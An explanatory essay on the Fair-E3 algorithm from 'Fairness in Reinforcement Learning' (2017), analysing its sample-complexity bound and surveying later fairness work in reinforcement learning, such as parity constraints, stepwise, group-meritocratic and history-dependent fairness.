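Whenever the firm in the hiring example had an unfamiliar workforce and applicant pool, it would choose between the two pools by coin toss for H rounds. It could begin to prefer one pool only after many such trials from the same state, and only if the other was clearly worse or the difference was too small to matter.

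### Theorem 6, factor by factor

Theorem 6 of *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* gives the number of rounds after which Fair-E3 is ε-optimal:

Õ( n⁵ · T* · k^(1/(1−γ)+5) / (min{α⁴, ε⁴} · ε² · (1−γ)¹²) )

The Õ notation omits constants and logarithmic factors. The formula gives a larger value than necessary because it combines the worst powers from m₁ and m₂, while the definition of a known state requires only the larger of the two.

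- **n⁵**: In the worst case all n states have to become known, and m₂ grows as n⁴. Doubling the number of states multiplies the bound by 32.
- **T***: Every attempt to explore or exploit lasts for a number of rounds proportional to the mixing time.
- **min{α⁴, ε⁴}**: The model has to be accurate enough for both the fairness tolerance and the performance target.
- **ε²**: One factor of 1/ε covers failed escapes, and the other covers the good rounds needed to outweigh the poor ones during exploration.
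- **(1−γ)¹²**: Most of this comes from H⁸, because H grows slightly faster than 1/(1−γ).
- **k^(1/(1−γ)+5)**: This is the cost of estimating Q* from random trajectories.

The printed proof undercounts the exploration steps. It includes about T*/ε attempts but omits the 2T* rounds that each attempt lasts, so the bound should contain T*² instead of T*. A sharper version of step 3 brings this factor back to T*. Since no discounted total can exceed 1/(1−γ), an escape succeeds with probability above β(1−γ), which doesn't shrink as T* grows. The corrections to the cut-off, the lemma and this count come from an independent check, not a published erratum. None of them changes the exponential factor.

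### How large the numbers are

With two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the horizon is ln(0.01)/ln(0.9), or about 44 rounds. The factor k^(H+3) in the definition of a known state is then about 10¹⁴ trajectories. A lender making a million random decisions a day would need about 14 million years to complete that many trajectories for a single state.

Theorem 6 uses 1/(1−γ) in place of H, which is roughly ln(1/(ε(1−γ)))/(1−γ). This makes its bound look far better, since 2^(1/(1−γ)+5) is only 32,768. Leaving out a logarithm is harmless when it multiplies the whole bound, but this one is in the exponent. Here the logarithm is about 4.4, so including it changes 2¹⁰ to 2⁴⁴.

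The paper calls Fair-E3's dependence on 1/(1−γ) "tight", which is too strong because the upper and lower bounds can be very far apart. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the repaired chain forces a fair learner to wait about 10⁴⁸ rounds, whereas the k^(H+3) in the upper bound is about 10²⁰⁸ at ε = 0.1.

The abstract's description of the algorithm as "polynomial time" is correct only for a fixed γ, and even then the degree of the polynomial depends on γ. For example, with γ = 0.9 and two actions (k = 2), halving ε lengthens the horizon H by 6.6 rounds and multiplies k^(H+3) by about 96.

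The next table compares the two requirements for a known state, assuming ten states, two actions, α = ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and constants set to 1.

| γ | Horizon H | k^(H+3) | m₁, for Q* | m₂, for rewards and transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 18 | 10⁶ | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁸ |
| 0.9 | 44 | 10¹⁴ | 10²⁰ | 10²² |
| 0.95 | 104 | 10³² | 10³⁸ | 10²⁵ |
| 0.99 | 688 | 10²⁰⁸ | 10²¹⁵ | 10³¹ |

Up to γ = 0.9, the larger requirement is m₂, which Fair-E3 inherits from E3. In that range, the bounds are evidence that the analysis of both algorithms is crude, but not that fairness requires much more data. At γ = 0.95, estimating Q* takes 10¹³ times as many trajectories as the rest of the algorithm, so the fairness rule accounts for almost all the data required.

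Kearns and Singh admitted that their bounds for E3 were far too large for practical use, but they expected an implementation to do much better on natural problems. There is less reason to expect this of Fair-E3. Someone running E3 can declare states known early and check whether the rewards are still good. If they did the same with Fair-E3, they would lose the fairness guarantee, and they couldn't tell from the rewards whether the algorithm had favoured worse actions.

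### What the algorithm assumes

The paper assumes that the starting state has no effect on a policy's long-run behaviour (the unichain assumption), which rules out avoidable traps. For example, the assumption fails for a lender that can go bankrupt through a run of bad loans and never reopen, if another policy would have kept it in business. Such a lender would also have good reason not to choose at random for H rounds. Kearns and Singh extended E3 to MDPs with traps by lowering the target to what a policy can earn from its worst starting state.

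The main analysis also treats T* as known. Jabbari and colleagues remove this assumption by running Fair-E3 with T* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, until the good later rounds outweigh the early ones. The learning time remains polynomial in T*.

The requirement for a small, finite set of states that the algorithm can recognise is harder to drop. Fair-E3 learns about each state separately and has to return to it many times. If a firm described its workforce and applicant pool with just 20 yes-or-no features, it would have about a million states, and n⁵ alone would be about 10³⁰. The trajectory method of Kearns and colleagues can handle even infinitely many states if the learner considers only a limited class of policies. That would help with m₁ if the class contained an optimal policy, but m₂ would still grow as n⁴.

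The paper reports no experiments, so it offers no evidence of how Fair-E3 would perform with fewer trajectories than the proof requires.

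## What later research kept and changed

Later researchers have adopted the setting of *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* more often than its fairness rule. Anka Reuel and Devin Ma (2024), in a survey also titled *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, credit the 2017 paper with starting the field. They sort definitions of fairness into eight families, and the one they call "Q-value based" contains only the 2017 paper's exact rule and its two relaxations. Most of the other families concern how evenly a system divides rewards or resources among people.

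In *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gajane, Saxena and colleagues classify the paper under individual fairness and list four criticisms of meritocratic rules. The rules let the learner choose an option every time even if it is only slightly better, and they don't restrain the learner when one option is far better. They also don't correct for past inequities or biased data, and they assume that someone can measure true quality. The last criticism applies to the reward in Jabbari and colleagues' paper rather than to Q*, which their algorithm has to learn. If the reward is a biased measure of productivity, Q* is biased too.

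The survey also describes an alternative, calibrated fairness, which requires choosing each option with a probability equal to its chance of turning out best. A candidate with a 60 per cent chance of outperforming the only rival would get the job 60 per cent of the time. The 2017 rule would let the firm hire that candidate every time.

### When fairness and reward conflict

Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019) raise a more basic objection in *Fairness with Dynamics*. Under the 2017 rule the optimal policy is always fair, so anyone who knows the transition probabilities can find the best fair policy by maximising reward. The constraints Wen and colleagues propose can conflict with reward, because they measure individuals' outcomes separately from the decision-maker's reward. In their lending model, the bank's reward is its expected profit minus a penalty for risk, and an applicant gains 1 whenever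 the bank offers them a loan. Demographic parity requires the discounted average of this gain to be equal for majority and minority applicants.

This is a problem in constrained reinforcement learning, which has the standard form:

maximise E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] subject to E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …] ≤ d

Here cₜ is a cost in round t, such as harm to someone, and d is the limit. Wen and colleagues limit the gap between the two groups' average gains.

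A limit on total cost lets a policy offset a high cost in one round with low costs in others. With γ = 0.9 and d = 1, a policy may incur a cost of 0.1 in every round, or a cost of 1 in the first round and none afterwards. The 2017 rule applies a separate condition to every pair of actions in every state and round, so meeting the conditions later can't make up for a violation now.

Choosing actions uniformly at random always satisfies the 2017 rule, but Wen and colleagues prove that in some MDPs no policy satisfies parity. In some others, the best policy that satisfies parity has to randomise, whereas an MDP without constraints always has a deterministic optimal policy.

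Wen and colleagues use a linear program to find the best policy under fairness constraints in polynomial time, provided that the decision-maker knows the MDP, the MDP is finite, and nobody's group membership changes. The program's variables are λ(s,a), the discounted share of rounds in which the system is in state s and the decision-maker takes action a. The expected reward and each group's average gain are weighted sums of these shares, and the transition probabilities determine the linear equations that the shares must satisfy.

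They also ran a simulation based on FICO credit scores, with white applicants as the majority and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants as the minority. The state describes what the bank believes about an applicant's chance of repaying. Repayment improves the state. Default worsens it, and so does refusal, because a refused applicant may turn to more expensive loans. The table shows the results for parity with a tolerated gap of 0.1.

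| Policy | Bank's reward | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Race-blind, no constraint | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Parity, ignoring how decisions change applicants | 10.41 | 0.14 |
| Parity, including how decisions change applicants | 10.40 | 0.10 |
| Same chance of a loan for everyone | 10.00 | 0 |

Parity within the tolerance reduces the bank's reward by only 0.3 per cent. This is weak evidence about real lending, because Wen and colleagues chose several parameters by hand, including the harm from a refusal. They also set the interest rate so that the average applicant is profitable, which means that even a bank that ignored creditworthiness would lose only 4 per cent. A lender with thinner margins might lose much more from parity.

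The race-blind policy is optimal here, so it satisfies approximate-action fairness at every α despite a gap of 42 percentage points. The two actions in this model are to lend and to refuse, so the 2017 rule compares lending to an applicant with refusing the same applicant, and never compares two applicants. In the hiring example, the actions were different populations to hire from. Whom the rule protects therefore depends on how the designer defines the actions.

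### The reply: fairness while learning

Jabbari and colleagues can accept the objection, since they state in their abstract that fairness is consistent with the optimal policy. They study the period before the algorithm knows that policy. On the 30-state chain, the algorithm waits about a billion rounds only because it has to find out whether there is a prize. But the objection shows that the rule does not protect against profitable discrimination once learning is over.

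Wen and colleagues also consider learning, and they want parity to hold throughout it. In their method each applicant is an episode of T steps. For the first N₀ applicants, the bank uses a policy that ignores the applicant's state. If an applicant's gain depends only on the action, such a policy gives both groups the same average gain, whatever the transition probabilities. The bank then estimates those probabilities and commits to the best policy for the estimated model. Up to a logarithm and constants, with S the number of states and ε the tolerated gap:

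N₀ = T²S² / (λ₀²ε²)

λ₀ is the smallest share of rounds that the initial policy spends on any combination of state and action, and the proof assumes that it is above zero. Over N applicants, the total loss of reward grows as N^(2/3) if the tolerance shrinks as N^(−1/3). (The paper prints N^(−2/3), which would require more than N exploratory applicants.)

This bears on the question at the end of the 2017 paper of whether any meaningful fairness notion allows learning in time polynomial in all parameters. Wen and colleagues' formula contains no exponential term, and parity makes the chain easy to traverse. A policy that chose R with probability 29/30 in every state, for both groups, would reach the last of 30 states after about 50 rounds on average. Parity allows this policy because it restricts differences between groups, not between actions.

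However, λ₀ can itself be exponentially small. Suppose the onward action is R in about half of the states and L in the rest. A policy that ignores the state then gets through all 30 states at most about once in 530 million attempts. This is a weakness of the method and not necessarily of the constraint, because a better algorithm might still learn quickly under parity. The method also needs many applicants in easy cases. With ten states, two actions, ten steps per applicant, rewards of at most 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the full formula gives about 460 billion exploratory applicants, even if exploration is perfectly uniform.

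It is also debatable whether parity is "meaningful" in the sense of the question. Jabbari and colleagues cite earlier work on its drawbacks. Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025) describe one of them in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*: a firm could meet a parity target by hiring underqualified women, then later cite their poor performance as a reason to hire more men.

### Groups instead of actions

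Parity on average over time allows a lender to treat a group badly in one period and make up for it in another. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, prevent this by requiring parity at every time step. A randomly chosen member of either group must have the same chance of a positive decision. Another version requires this only for qualified members. Jabbari and colleagues also require fairness in every round but, as Deng and colleagues point out, between actions rather than groups.

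Neither rule implies the other. The firm that tosses a coin whenever group B has the better candidate follows the 2017 rule, but it gives A three quarters of the jobs, which violates stepwise parity. If A has the better candidate in 70 per cent of rounds, the firm can reach parity with the least loss of reward by hiring B's slightly weaker candidate in the 20 per cent of rounds where A's lead is smallest, but this breaks the exact 2017 rule.

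Group fairness constraints also change how an algorithm may explore. Deng and colleagues add a bonus to the estimated reward of rarely tried actions, a form of optimism that the 2017 rule generally excludes. The learner may favour an unfamiliar action under a group constraint as long as both groups receive positive decisions equally often.

Their guarantee during learning is weaker, however, because the algorithm tolerates a gap that shrinks from episode to episode. Deng and colleagues prove that the violations and the shortfall in reward vanish as episodes accumulate. Jabbari and colleagues had asked whether one could relax the every-round condition without permitting discrimination. A limit on the gap between two groups' rates partly answers that question, because it protects a small group as much as a large one, but it doesn't protect a subgroup that the designer hasn't named. In every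 episode, the learner also has to solve a type of optimisation problem that is NP-hard in general, so Deng and colleagues solve relaxed versions.

Grazzi, Akhavan and colleagues (2022), in *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits*, keep the idea of merit but measure it within each group. Their fair policy picks the candidate who ranks highest within their own group. Suppose rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 10 in group A and from 0 to 6 in group B. An A candidate worth 7 beats 70 per cent of group A, and a B candidate worth 5 beats 83 per cent of group B, so the policy picks the B candidate. The bandit rule that preceded the 2017 paper forbids favouring the B candidate, whose reward is lower. Grazzi and colleagues argue that comparing rewards directly across groups is unfair when one group's rewards are lower because of discrimination or because it had less money to acquire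 skills.

Their rule also makes exploration easier. If candidates from different groups are independent and rewards vary continuously, every group is equally likely to supply the top-ranked candidate. A fair policy then selects each of the K groups with probability 1/K and gathers data on all of them without a separate exploration phase. No learner can satisfy the rule in every round, so Grazzi and colleagues bound the total shortfall in rank over T rounds, which grows roughly as K³ + √(dT) for candidates with d features.

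In an experiment with US census data, the algorithm chose among ten candidates per round from the six largest ethnic groups, with an estimate of income as the reward. It selected roughly the same percentage of each group's candidates, while two reward-maximising algorithms selected smaller percentages from four of the groups. It also earned more reward than random selection. All of this work concerns bandits, where hiring decisions don't affect who applies later. It doesn't address how to rank candidates within a group when the firm's own choices change that group's distribution.

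### Fairness that depends on the past

Jabbari and colleagues left open whether a fairness guarantee could apply across time, and not only across the actions available at one moment, without a large loss of performance. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) provides definitions for such a guarantee. Its example is the distribution of 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries. Under one plan, country A receives 20,000 doses a month for two months, and then country B receives the same. Under the other, each country receives 10,000 a month for four months. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses under either plan, but under the first, B waits two months for any.

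Whether a shipment is fair therefore depends on earlier shipments. In Alamdari and colleagues' framework, one function turns the history into a measure of how well each person or country has done so far, and another combines these measures into a fairness score. The designer also chooses whether to check fairness only at the end (long-term fairness), at regular intervals (periodic fairness), at every step (anytime fairness), or whenever some condition holds (bounded fairness), for example after each million doses.

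A periodic check on the number of hires would expose the firm that gives group A three quarters of the jobs. Adding the tally to the MDP's state would not be enough under the 2017 rule, because Q* measures only the decision-maker's reward, and the tally would affect Q* only if the designer made the reward depend on it.

Memory also enlarges the learning problem. A counter with 101 values multiplies the number of states by 101, and the n⁵ in the bound for Fair-E3 by about 10¹⁰. Alamdari and colleagues reduce this problem with FairQCM, which supplements real experience with counterfactual experience. They report that it learns fair policies from less data than methods that use the whole history or a neural memory. But FairQCM aims for a high expected fairness score and does not guarantee that each decision made during learning is fair. Reuel and Ma list guarantees throughout a system's runtime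 as a subject for future research, although such a guarantee was already the starting point of the 2017 paper.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

FAReL, by Cimpean and colleagues, replaces the fixed fairness rule with a choice among policies. It expresses each notion of fairness as a number computed from the history, where zero means perfectly fair and negative values measure the difference in treatment. The algorithm treats reward and several of these numbers as separate objectives and learns a range of policies, from which the people responsible can pick a compromise. In simulated hiring and fraud detection, it found fairer policies with only a minor loss of reward. Policies that were fair to groups were not always fair to individuals, or vice versa.

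Cimpean and colleagues give a reason for not relying on the 2017 rule, using the example of a bank that flags more transactions from one continent because fraud is more common there. This may satisfy a meritocratic rule, but it may be inappropriate if the continent is the only ground for suspicion. They also cite the paper, less accurately, for the claim that exact definitions of fairness can be intractable. Jabbari and colleagues defined exact fairness without difficulty and proved that learning under it takes exponentially long.

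In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) define fairness by group averages instead of the individual choices used in the 2017 paper. They study a lender whose borrowers' credit scores rise after repayment and fall after default. A policy is fair if the mean scores of two groups end up within α of each other. The price of fairness is the largest share of the lender's best possible profit that this requirement can cost.

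For a single round of lending, they prove that the price approaches 100 per cent as α approaches zero, even if the two groups start with almost identical score distributions. Over many rounds, it can fall to zero. The lender selects everyone whose score is expected to rise. It loses money on some of them at first, but earns it back once their scores have improved. This is close to the argument for temporary affirmative action in the first version of the 2017 paper.

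The long-term result needs strong assumptions. To get a price of exactly zero, Jabbari and Wang assume that the lender observes several outcomes per person before it updates a score, that the tolerated gap isn't too small, and that everyone's expected score change is a positive whole number, which means lending helps every borrower on average. They also simulated a million people over 100 rounds, in a setting that didn't meet all of the assumptions behind their theorems. The investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more than a policy that maximised immediate profit and two policies that constrained the gap in each round.

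In this model the lender already knows how likely people with each score are to repay, so it doesn't face the difficulty of learning that the 2017 theorems are about. Jabbari and Wang summarise the earlier paper as showing that meritocratic fairness is incompatible with maximising utility, which is misleading because the two conflict only while the algorithm is learning. They cite the paper again when they suggest, as future work, enforcing their group criterion at every time step instead of only at the end.
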